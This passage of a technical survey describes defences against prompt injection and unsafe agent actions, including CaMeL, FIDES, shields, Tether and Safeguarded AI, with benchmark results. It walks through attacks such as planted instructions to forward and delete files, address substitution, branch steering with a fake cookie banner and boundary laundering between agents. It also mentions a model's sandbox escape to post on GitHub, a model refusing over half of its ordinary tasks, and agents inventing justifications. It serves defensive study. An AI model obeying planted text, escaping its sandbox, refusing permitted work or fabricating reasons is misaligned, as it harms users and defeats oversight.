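The model learns in training how to respond to the mark. Rotated vectors pass through the same layers as unrotated ones, and no component blocks an action because the request came from data. The Llama and Qwen models with ASIDE still followed between 17 and 36 per cent of the probes in the data, counting only probes they could answer when given as instructions. Penman's other experiments show how much the meaning of a mark depends on training. With different training, the same kind of overlay made a model treat a Racket program as if it were Python, and rewrite it in Python when asked for a copy. An overlay meant to produce answers in Spanish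 worked 74 per cent of the time, and one meant to produce haiku worked 18 per cent.

Penman compares the injection overlay to a processor's non-executable marker, but the processor never runs marked memory, whatever it contains. The mask on private experts is equally strict, but a model that blocked out an email could not summarise it. The model has to read the text closely enough to use it without following any instructions in it, and the same layers handle both tasks. Attackers who adapt to these defences still succeed more often than the fixed tests suggest, although some newer designs resist them better than earlier ones did.

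A mark is therefore a much stronger hint than a delimiter, but it is not a guarantee. It also protects only against hostile or misleading text. Someone who has the weights can leave out the rotation or retrain the model, and the mark doesn't help if an operator labels a source wrongly. In HoS the model's own output counts as trusted, so if the model copies a planted sentence into its notes, the copy is unmarked.

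Some tasks also require a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps for installing a program. In the GitHub case, the model may have needed some of the benchmark's instructions to run the test at all. Shilov and colleagues note that their method doesn't determine which sources to trust or which instructions the user has authorised. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with systems such as CaMeL, which enforce the separation in the code around the model.

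## CaMeL: separating the planner from the text it reads

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) keeps untrusted text, such as a hostile email, away from the model that chooses an agent's actions. With ASIDE, the model still reads the email and has to resist it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes CaMeL, which works with existing language models and leaves their weights unchanged.

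### The dual-model pattern

The idea goes back to *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison described the worst prompt injections as *confused deputy* attacks, in which a program with few privileges tricks a more privileged one into misusing its authority. He proposed splitting an assistant into two models and a controller. The *privileged model* takes the user's request and can use tools. The *quarantined model* reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text, but has no tools. The controller is ordinary software that passes information between them.

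Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1. The privileged model receives only the name. It requests a summary of $VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as $VAR2. The privileged model then sends the controller a command to show $VAR2 to the user. A hostile instruction in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the assistant delete anything. As the one exception to the separation, Willison allowed the quarantined model to report a choice from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the choice is on the list.

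Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model.

Debenedetti and colleagues found another weakness in Willison's design, which he acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). For example, a user might ask the assistant to send Bob a document and say that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then sends the document as planned, but to the attacker. To prevent this, CaMeL records where every value came from and checks that record before it acts.

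### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Monday's minutes to a client and adds that her address is in the project notes, a file that people outside the company can edit. The privileged model receives this request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
notes = read_file("project notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find the client's email address",
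                          notes, EmailAddress)
minutes = read_file("Monday minutes")
send_email(recipient=address, body=minutes)
```

The program is complete before the assistant opens either file. An interpreter then runs it step by step and attaches two tags to every value: its *sources* and its permitted *readers*. (Computer security calls such tags capabilities, which have nothing to do with a model's abilities.)

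| Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| notes | A file that outsiders can edit | Everyone on the project |
| address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone on the project |
| minutes | A file written by the user | The user's team and the client |

In the second step, the quarantined model reads the notes and must return something in the form of an email address. Because the address comes from the notes, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.

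Before the last step, the interpreter runs the *policy* for sending email. A policy is a small function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Suppose this one requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source, such as the user's request or contact list, and that the recipient be allowed to read the message. The client is allowed to read the minutes, but her address came from an untrusted file, so the system asks the user to confirm it.

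Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to forward every project file to Eve and delete the originals. The program has no step that forwards or deletes files, and the quarantined model has no tools. Its output can only become the value of `address`, so the attacker can't add a tool call, change the order of the steps or open another file.

The attacker can still make the quarantined model return Eve's address. The fixed program would then email her the minutes, because it sends them to whatever `address` contains. Only the policy prevents this. The interpreter blocks the email because Eve's address comes from an untrusted source and she is not a permitted reader.

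Some wrong values also satisfy part of the policy. If the attacker substitutes the address of a team member who is allowed to read the minutes, the user's confirmation is the only protection left. If the user had asked for a summary of the notes, hostile text could have changed the summary's content without changing who received it.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the usual test for such systems, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. Testers pursue about 35 attacker goals by planting instructions in the tool results. Debenedetti and colleagues claimed that CaMeL "effectively solves" the benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks.

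CaMeL's policies block some harmless tasks. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) independently tested CaMeL, along with its own extension of CaMeL, without attacks and using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, neither system's program did what the user had asked. A stronger planner might have avoided this. Both systems blocked 17 tasks for breaking a policy. The remaining nine succeeded only with the extension, mostly because CaMeL blocked them because of facts that become known only while the program runs.

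CaMeL's policies therefore stopped at least 17 harmless tasks and perhaps as many as 26, or about a quarter. A system could ask the user to approve these actions instead of blocking them, but Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who are constantly asked for approval start to agree without reading. The run did not include an unprotected agent, so it doesn't show how many tasks in total failed because of CaMeL.

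Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured the effect on attacks in a version of AgentDojo they adapted so that one agent delegates work to several specialised ones. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. They used no policies, so the results show the effect of the fixed program alone. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in every agent |
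|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The newest models resisted nearly all of these attacks without help, although Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks with no attack present. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading the zero for GPT-5.5 as immunity. The attacks in AgentDojo are fixed, and in large-scale tests, attackers who adapted to their target have succeeded against every frontier model. CaMeL's main advantage over a well-trained model is therefore its guarantee, which does not depend on how clever the hostile text is.

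The researchers tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for teams of agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The tasks are difficult for CaMeL partly because its planner must write code to handle tool results it has never seen. The researchers had to add a description of every tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well.

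### FIDES: labels instead of a finished program

Microsoft's FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System) also tracks where values came from, but its planner chooses one action at a time, as an ordinary agent does. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One states whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. A value derived from two others gets the stricter combination of their labels:

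- trusted combined with untrusted = untrusted
- {Ana, Ben, Cleo} ∩ {Ben, Cleo, Dev} = {Ben, Cleo}

The conversation also has a label. If the planner reads one untrusted email, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy then blocks any consequential action. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool result from the planner whenever the result would make the conversation's label stricter. The planner sees a variable name instead, along with any trusted parts of the result, such as a date that the mail server added.

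When the planner needs to know what a hidden value contains, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to an item on a list. FIDES includes the type of answer in the label, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email where it would reject free text. A yes-or-no answer can still be wrong, but it is too short to contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of ordinary tasks completed when there were no attacks. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

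| Agent | Office | Travel | Bank | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with labels and policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

After the researchers corrected for misgraded cases, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without policies, and none succeeded against any agent with policies. FIDES without policies let 21 attacks through, because nothing prevented the planner from opening the hidden values. The policies therefore provide the security, while hiding values lets the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise block. On average, FIDES completed 8 per cent more tasks than the ordinary agent with policies when using GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when using o1, a stronger reasoning model.

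The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This probably made these results look better than they would be in an office, where an administrator would have to label data without knowing where the next attack will come from.

### What the guarantee covers and what it assumes

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's basic guarantee as *control-flow integrity*. The agent's tool calls can only follow a program fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of that program runs but can't add a new one. This guarantee holds without any policies. To keep the values passed to tools safe, CaMeL guarantees only that the interpreter will enforce whatever policies exist.

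Both guarantees assume that the user's request is trustworthy. If someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request, the privileged model treats it as an instruction. The system also trusts the output of some tools, and trusting the wrong tool would let an attacker's data pass the checks. Debenedetti and colleagues list the need to write and maintain the policies among CaMeL's main limitations.

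The interpreter belongs to the trusted computing base, so a fault in it could void the guarantee. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python. Models write Python well, but strong guarantees about the flow of information are difficult to make because the language doesn't fix the type of a variable in advance, lets errors change which code runs next, and allows a program to inspect and change itself.

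The guarantee also offers little assurance about the planner itself. A planner that misunderstood the request, or had aims of its own, could write a harmful program without any outside influence. The policies would still apply to each tool call, and a person could read the program before it ran, but the interpreter would make any harmful calls that the policies permitted.

Information can also leak through the agent's choices. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only when the company's account is overdrawn. The email may contain nothing private, but the supplier can infer from receiving it that the account is overdrawn. FIDES guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which covers data that is copied directly but not such inferences. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such inferences too would rule out most visible actions once an agent had read anything private.

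CaMeL applies its policies to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as that the agent must eventually resolve or escalate every security ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to add such rules. It maps the possible paths through the planner's program and checks them all before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends the planner a description of that path and prompts it to correct the program. CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in advance. The other six depended at least partly on information available only while the program runs.

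### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

The main objection to CaMeL is that many useful tasks can't be planned before the agent has read anything. An assistant that is told to deal with today's to-do list can't know which tools it needs until it opens the list. Costa and colleagues make this distinction precise. If S(d) is the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the data are d, the task is *data-independent* when

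⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible data d

A task is data-independent if at least one sequence of steps works whatever the data turn out to be. Sending the minutes is data-independent because the steps are the same for any address. The researchers classify 77 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way. The share of tasks that depend on the data is 5 per cent in the office setting but 44 per cent in the banking setting. Research and debugging probably depend on the data much more, since each result helps determine the next step, so AgentDojo may make fixed plans look more practical than they are.

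One answer is to plan for every likely situation in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner never sees the screen. It writes a program that repeatedly describes what is on the screen, checks the description for an expected condition, such as a visible cookie banner, and picks one of the prepared responses. These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four for AgentDojo, and around half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run never used.

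Foerster and colleagues report that this design kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of a large model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five separately written programs succeeded, as happened in 62 of 109 tasks. With one program per task, 31 were solved. A user can't safely try five programs in turn if the first one might send a payment. CaMeL used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the full history again at every step.

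A program with many branches also gives an attacker more paths to exploit. In *branch steering*, the attacker uses false information to send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for another purpose. The researchers put a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. The program already had a step for dealing with cookie banners, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. Some of these attacks succeeded even when the system compared the screenshot with the page's code or asked a second model. Policies are hard to apply here because a click at the same point on the screen could close a window or delete a file.

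Another answer is to let the plan change only in response to a limited set of messages. In *Kaer*, Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) consider teams in which one agent may be malicious. When an agent fails at its part of the job, it must choose a reason from a fixed list, and none of its other output reaches the planner. The planner then repairs the remaining steps with a fixed set of operations, and the system checks the new plan against the original policies.

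On a benchmark the researchers built for this purpose, Kaer with GPT-5.6 Sol blocked 92.3 per cent of attacks. ControlValve, an earlier defence that keeps to a policy fixed at the start, blocked 69.8 per cent, and an unprotected system blocked 35.0 per cent. Kaer also completed more ordinary tasks than ControlValve, 64.3 per cent against 54.3. Most successful attacks used false results from the malicious agent, and the basic design does not check those results. Kaer also replans only after a failure, so it doesn't change the plan when a successful step reveals a better approach.

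None of these designs handles cases where the user wants the agent to follow a document's instructions. FIDES blocked many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason, and Costa and colleagues consider those failures correct behaviour. A user could declare the document trusted, but its author would then have as much influence over the agent as the user does.

The case of the OpenAI model that posted its results on GitHub shows both sides of this trade-off. A CaMeL planner would not have read the benchmark's instructions to submit results there, so those instructions could not have added that step to its program. But the planner could hardly have written a program in advance for a long research task whose steps depended on earlier results.

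### Passing instructions between agents

A team of agents can still be attacked even when CaMeL protects each one. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinating and database agents' planners never saw it, but the coordinator's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to the attacker.

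The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, and it accounted for every attack that succeeded against CaMeL in their tests. They also prove that the gap exists in any hierarchy of agents that has at least one untrusted tool and lets agents freely pass tool results to one another as instructions. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each order into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it can refer to only by name. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, but the success rate on AssetOpsBench fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

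Hyland and colleagues argue for dividing work among narrow agents with connections that people can inspect. Given this result, those connections must also preserve the record of where each piece of text came from to protect against prompt injection.

### Putting the design to use

The code for CaMeL and FIDES is public, and Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT on Google's CaMeL code. All the results above come from benchmarks, where there are few tools and the researchers wrote the policies. A company would have to describe the output of every tool its agents use, decide which sources to trust, and write rules for actions that its staff may disagree about. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies and hopes for a version with well-chosen defaults.

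*Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends using the design in addition to sandboxing. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish an ordinary message from one that contains stolen data, but CaMeL can check where the contents came from. Willison also notes that the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. This improves privacy because the company that hosts the planner then receives the request but none of the documents.

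## Shields: removing forbidden actions before they are taken

A *shield* is a program between an agent and its environment that removes any action that could break a safety rule, either immediately or later. Unlike CaMeL's policies, which check one tool call at a time, a shield accounts for later steps, because an action that is harmless in itself can leave the agent with no safe choice at the next step.

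The idea of a shield comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what hardware and software can do. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Such an agent normally has to crash many times before it learns to avoid crashing. A shield should prevent the crashes during training as well as afterwards.

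### Computing which actions are safe

The designer of a shield has to supply a safety rule and a model of the environment. The rule specifies which *states*, or situations, must never occur. The model lists the states that each action could lead to. It can be rough, as long as it includes everything that could happen.

A program then works out the states from which the agent can obey the rule indefinitely, however the environment behaves. It starts with W₀, all the states the rule allows, and repeatedly removes those in which the agent has no safe action left:

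W_{k+1} = { s ∈ W_k : at least one action in s leads only to states in W_k }

The computation ends when a pass removes nothing. The remaining states form the *winning region*, W. In each of these states, the shield permits only actions whose possible results are all in W.

Consider a robot on this grid of six squares:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | C (icy) |
| D | E | Pit |

The robot moves one square up, down, left or right at each step and must never enter the pit. C is icy, so a robot that tries to leave it in any direction may slide down into the pit.

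W₀ contains A, B, C, D and E. The first pass removes C, because every action there might end in the pit. The second pass removes nothing, because the robot can move among the other four squares without entering C or the pit. The winning region is therefore A, B, D and E.

On E, the shield removes the move to the right, which leads straight into the pit. On B, it also removes the move to the right, because from C the robot might have no way to avoid falling in. A filter that checked only the next square would allow that move, since C is not the pit.

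Alshiekh and colleagues give a similar example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Its inlet valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time to limit wear. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule immediately, but the tank could be full three seconds later. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

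### Offering actions or correcting them

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. On B, the list would contain "left" and "down". A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. If the robot on B chose to go right, the shield might send it down instead. The agent can also rank several actions, in which case the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

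A post-posed shield works even on an agent that has finished training and has no information about the shield. But the developer can't remove the shield later, because an agent that has never experienced the result of an unsafe action may keep choosing it even though the shield blocks it.

In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, an agent learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The agent was still crashing at the end of training without a shield, but with one it never crashed and learned faster. Computing the shield took two seconds. In Seaquest, an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced rules about surfacing for oxygen and did not change the agent's score.

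These worlds were simple, and the number of states grows quickly in larger ones. A world with 30 true-or-false facts has more than a billion states. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) addresses this by splitting a problem into parts and computing their shields in parallel. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main obstacle is a lack of software that connects shields to standard training tools, and the paper's Python library is meant to fill that gap. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) updates the shield from data while the agent learns, and accepts a new safe region only if it passes a certification test.

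### Moving an action to the nearest safe one

Many machines choose actions from a continuous range, such as the speed of a motor, so a shield can't check every action in turn. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) added a *safety layer* to the end of an agent's neural network. The layer changes a proposed action by the smallest amount needed to satisfy a limit.

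Let c be a quantity that must not exceed C, such as the temperature in a data centre. A small neural network uses the current state to estimate g, which gives the effect of each part of an action on c. The predicted value after an action a is then c + g · a. If the agent proposes the action u, the safety layer replaces it with

a* = u − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g · u − C) / (g · g))

If u already satisfies the limit, λ is 0 and the action stays the same. Suppose the temperature is 24 degrees, the limit is 25, g is (2, 1) and the agent proposes (1, 1). The predicted temperature is 27, which is 2 degrees too high. Since g · g is 5, λ is 2/5, or 0.4, and the action becomes (0.2, 0.6), with a predicted temperature of exactly 25. The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time.

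Dalal and colleagues trained the prediction network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. The agent with the safety layer never broke a limit in ten training runs of each task. This result excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the agent crossed a limit. The usual alternative, a penalty for approaching the boundary, failed to prevent violations at any of the six settings they tried.

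The safety layer looks one step ahead using an approximate model and does not compute a winning region, so the researchers left a margin. In the ball tasks, corrections began when the ball came within 0.1 of the edge of a space one unit wide. This approach works because physical systems usually respond smoothly and an action's effects appear quickly, but it would not protect an agent from a trap many steps away.

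### Filters for language-model agents

Nobody has a ready-made model of everything that a language-model agent's tools and commands can affect, so the simplest approach is to write rules about the actions themselves. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule consists of a trigger, a condition to check and a response. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 71 per cent of the risky cases for agents that control physical devices, and 96 per cent of the cases they flagged were risky. They also identified 87 per cent of risky code, and prevented self-driving cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. The software applies the rules consistently, but it doesn't stop risky actions that the model wrote no rule for.

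*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the original method. It translates an organisation's written manual into formal rules about the order of tool calls and the values passed to them. A travel manual might require an agent to check the distance before booking, forbid flights under 500 kilometres, and allow business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason for the trip or never booked anything.

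MENTOR treats the task as a game in which the environment can return any tool result, and it blocks calls after which the agent could no longer comply with the manual. Agents that receive only a refusal often repeat the same call, so MENTOR also suggests a useful next step. The table shows the percentage of test cases in AgentOrca, a benchmark by other researchers, in which the agent succeeded in all five attempts.

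| Agent | Bank, no shield | Bank, MENTOR | Healthcare, no shield | Healthcare, MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0 | 76 | 0 | 85 |
| Qwen3 | 37 | 80 | 23 | 92 |
| Gemma 4 | 33 | 80 | 15 | 82 |
| Qwen3.6 | 82 | 90 | 87 | 92 |

On a benchmark from the same group as MENTOR, the gains for two commercial models ranged from 3 points (Claude Haiku 4.5 on retail tasks) to 27 points (GPT-5.4 mini on airline tasks). The software evaluates the rules exactly, but a language model writes them, and another language model turns the task description and free-text tool results into a form the rules can use. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that nothing proves the rules match the manual.

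### Rehearsing a command before allowing it

Shell commands are harder to filter than tool calls, because the text of a command may not reveal what it will do. A Python script, for example, can read, change or send almost any file. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, where it records the command's requests to the operating system and holds any outgoing network traffic. It then translates the record into basic actions, such as copying or uploading a file, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows all of them, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic; otherwise it discards both.

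Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not a confidential inventory. The agent uploads the report, copies the inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the inventory into the report also gave the report the inventory's "sensitive" label. If Tether can't determine whether data moved from one file to another, it treats the data as having moved.

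The researchers wrote the policy in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved seven properties of it, including that no sequence of allowed actions, however long, can send secret data to an outside host. The proofs don't cover the translation from operating system requests to basic actions, which the researchers tested by generating many file operations with known results.

Tether was evaluated on two benchmarks by replaying recorded sessions in which coding agents did ordinary work and, in some cases, also pursued a harmful side task. On one benchmark, it was compared with Auto Mode, a monitor that uses a language model to judge commands.

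| Monitor | Harmful sessions blocked | Ordinary sessions wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 2.3% |
| Auto Mode, default | 86.9% | 35.3% |
| Auto Mode, policy-aware | 82.4% | 14.7% |

Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions across both benchmarks and wrongly blocked 4.7 per cent of the ordinary ones. But Sistla and colleagues counted only sessions in which Tether could trace and interpret every action. They excluded sessions involving databases or background services, whose activity Tether can detect and block but not follow in detail. They also excluded attacks that break no rule about the movement of data, which might include a deliberate error in code the agent was asked to write. The benchmark sessions were recordings, so the agents couldn't try another route after a block. The researchers separately tested Tether against adversarial agents and fixed the gaps they found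 until no attack succeeded.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) extends policy checks to teams of agents, so a decision about one agent's action can depend on what another agent read earlier. This could help stop hostile text from passing between agents, as it did when CaMeL protected each agent individually.

### Safeguarded AI

The most ambitious proposal of this kind is ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funding body. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, proposed a *gatekeeper* that would ensure an AI system operates only within agreed limits. It has three main elements:

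- a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of the parts of the world that matter for the task
- a *specification*, which defines harm in the terms of that model and sets how probable it may be
- a *proof certificate*, which shows that the AI system meets the specification

AI systems would help to write the first two, and people would audit them. An AI system would also search for the proof, and a separate program, itself formally verified, would check it. Because checking a proof is mechanical, nobody would have to trust the system that found it. The guarantee would have the form

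P(harm | C) ≤ p for every starting condition C in the set I

where I contains all the conditions in which the system might plausibly have to work. Ordinary tests cover only a finite sample of cases. A revision of the plan also admitted systems that estimate such probabilities without proving strict bounds, which is closer to the use of a predictor as a guardrail in Scientist AI.

Dalrymple hoped to demonstrate the gatekeeper in at least one area, such as electricity grids, supply chains or clinical trials. He also hoped the results would persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees.

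In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* that it had stopped selecting a team for the programme's machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon. He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for machine learning to tools for modelling and proof, and judged that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

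ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for applications in physical systems and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects instead, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. Earlier projects on physical systems will run to their planned end, and Ammann expects to return to such applications as the tools improve. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

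There is good evidence that formal proof can secure software. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defence programme in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Those components were conventional programs, and a neural network that controls a power grid is much harder to verify. The cancelled funding call would have supported work on applications of that kind.

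### When the model or the rule is wrong

If the designer of the grid example had not known about the ice on C, the shield would have let the robot go there. In the original method, once the environment does something the model rules out, the computation counts the agent as having won, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. The rule can also be incomplete, so a robot that stays out of the pit can still block a fire exit if nobody wrote a rule about exits.

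Both problems are manageable in a fenced robot cell. Engineers know the equations of motion, sensors measure the important quantities, and harm can be defined by limits on force or distance. A power grid is far larger, but its physics is also well understood and its operators already work with numerical limits. Even so, Ammann warns that directly proving that a neural network keeps a grid stable may be infeasible. She suggests using *neural certificates*, which are functions that a network learns and that are much easier to check than to find.

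On the open internet, an agent deals with people and programs that nobody has modelled, and the effects of its actions depend on how they react. The same email can be a useful reminder to one person and part of a fraud against another. No formula captures what it means to deceive someone, and a model of what is safe to click on would soon be out of date.

Narrow rules can still help. Tether's policy can include a list of permitted hosts, which would have forbidden the OpenAI model's upload to GitHub. But the upload depended on a sandbox escape, and Sistla and colleagues explicitly exclude such escapes from what Tether protects against.

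Proponents reply that a gatekeeper needs to model only what matters for its task, and that the model can include uncertainty instead of a single prediction. Alshiekh and colleagues argue that some model is unavoidable whenever the safety of an action depends on the situation. Ammann adds that AI systems can do most of the modelling and proof, so people can concentrate on auditing the assumptions and specifications. A monitor can also compare what happens with the model's predictions and raise an alarm when they disagree.

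This reply is convincing for systems with a safe fallback, such as a robot that can stop or a grid that can switch to a backup controller when the alarm sounds. But an agent can't recall a sent email or a published file. The auditing is also demanding, because a proof checker can reject a false proof but can't detect that a specification leaves out an important kind of harm.

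## Scientist AI: a predictor without goals of its own

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. The design restricts *agency*, the ability to pursue goals by acting on the world, whereas data filtering and removable modules restrict knowledge of particular subjects. A Scientist AI could know as much virology as anyone. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it as a safer alternative to general-purpose agents in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Bengio, Richardson and colleagues added a formal safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Many of these researchers work at LawZero, a Canadian research organisation. The evidence for the design is still mainly theoretical.

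### Three pillars of agency

The 2025 proposal divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions a system can take. *Goal-directedness* is a tendency to prefer some outcomes to others. *Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but completely paralysed, may be highly intelligent and have strong preferences but has no affordances.

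Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is dangerous in the ways they fear only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. A self-driving car, for example, has goals and can act, but its intelligence is narrow. Scientist AI keeps its intelligence broad and limits the other two. Its training should give it no goals, and its only action is to report a probability. They limit both because agency comes in degrees and a single limit might be incomplete.

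A language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed by the Scientist AI proposal's definition, although later training usually makes it so. Even without that training, the model can behave like an agent. If the prompt describes someone with a goal, the most likely continuation is what that person would write. Scientist AI is therefore meant to predict facts about the world instead of the words people use.

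### From texts to probabilities

The central component is the *Predictor*. It receives a statement y and a context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. It keeps no memory between queries. Training pushes its estimates towards the *Bayesian posterior*:

P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

P₀ is the *prior*, which gives every possible theory of the world a starting probability, higher for shorter theories. D_n is a dataset of n records. The posterior gives more weight to theories that explain the records well, then averages their predictions.

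Suppose one theory, with a weight of 0.9, implies a 1 per cent chance that a new drug damages the liver. Another, with a weight of 0.1, implies a 60 per cent chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 6.9 per cent. A system that kept only the leading theory would put the risk at just 1 per cent.

An ordinary language model learns from text that contains lies, flattery and people's attempts to get what they want. Scientist AI's developers would rewrite the text before training, in a step called *epistemic contextualisation*. In an example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, a company calls its product safe, and the dataset would record that the company said so on a particular date. Only direct measurements, computational results and proven statements would count as facts.

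The Predictor also has to learn whether such claims are true. For each recorded claim, training therefore includes "the claim is true" among the possible explanations for why someone made it. If many independent sources report the same thing, its truth may explain their reports better than a separate motive for each. A user can then ask how likely the product is to be safe, rather than how likely the company is to say it is.

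The same rewriting step would turn a planted instruction into a record that someone wrote it, which is similar to what ASIDE aims to do. However, Bengio and colleagues do not include prompt injection in their safety guarantee. They also specify only what the rewriting must achieve and give no algorithm for it. A mistake could be serious, because if a false claim were recorded as a fact, the Predictor would treat it as something it had observed.

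### A generator checked by an estimator

A neural network's immediate answer to a hard question may be unreliable. The design therefore adds an *Explainer*, which generates statements that might help answer the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how it would affect the answer.

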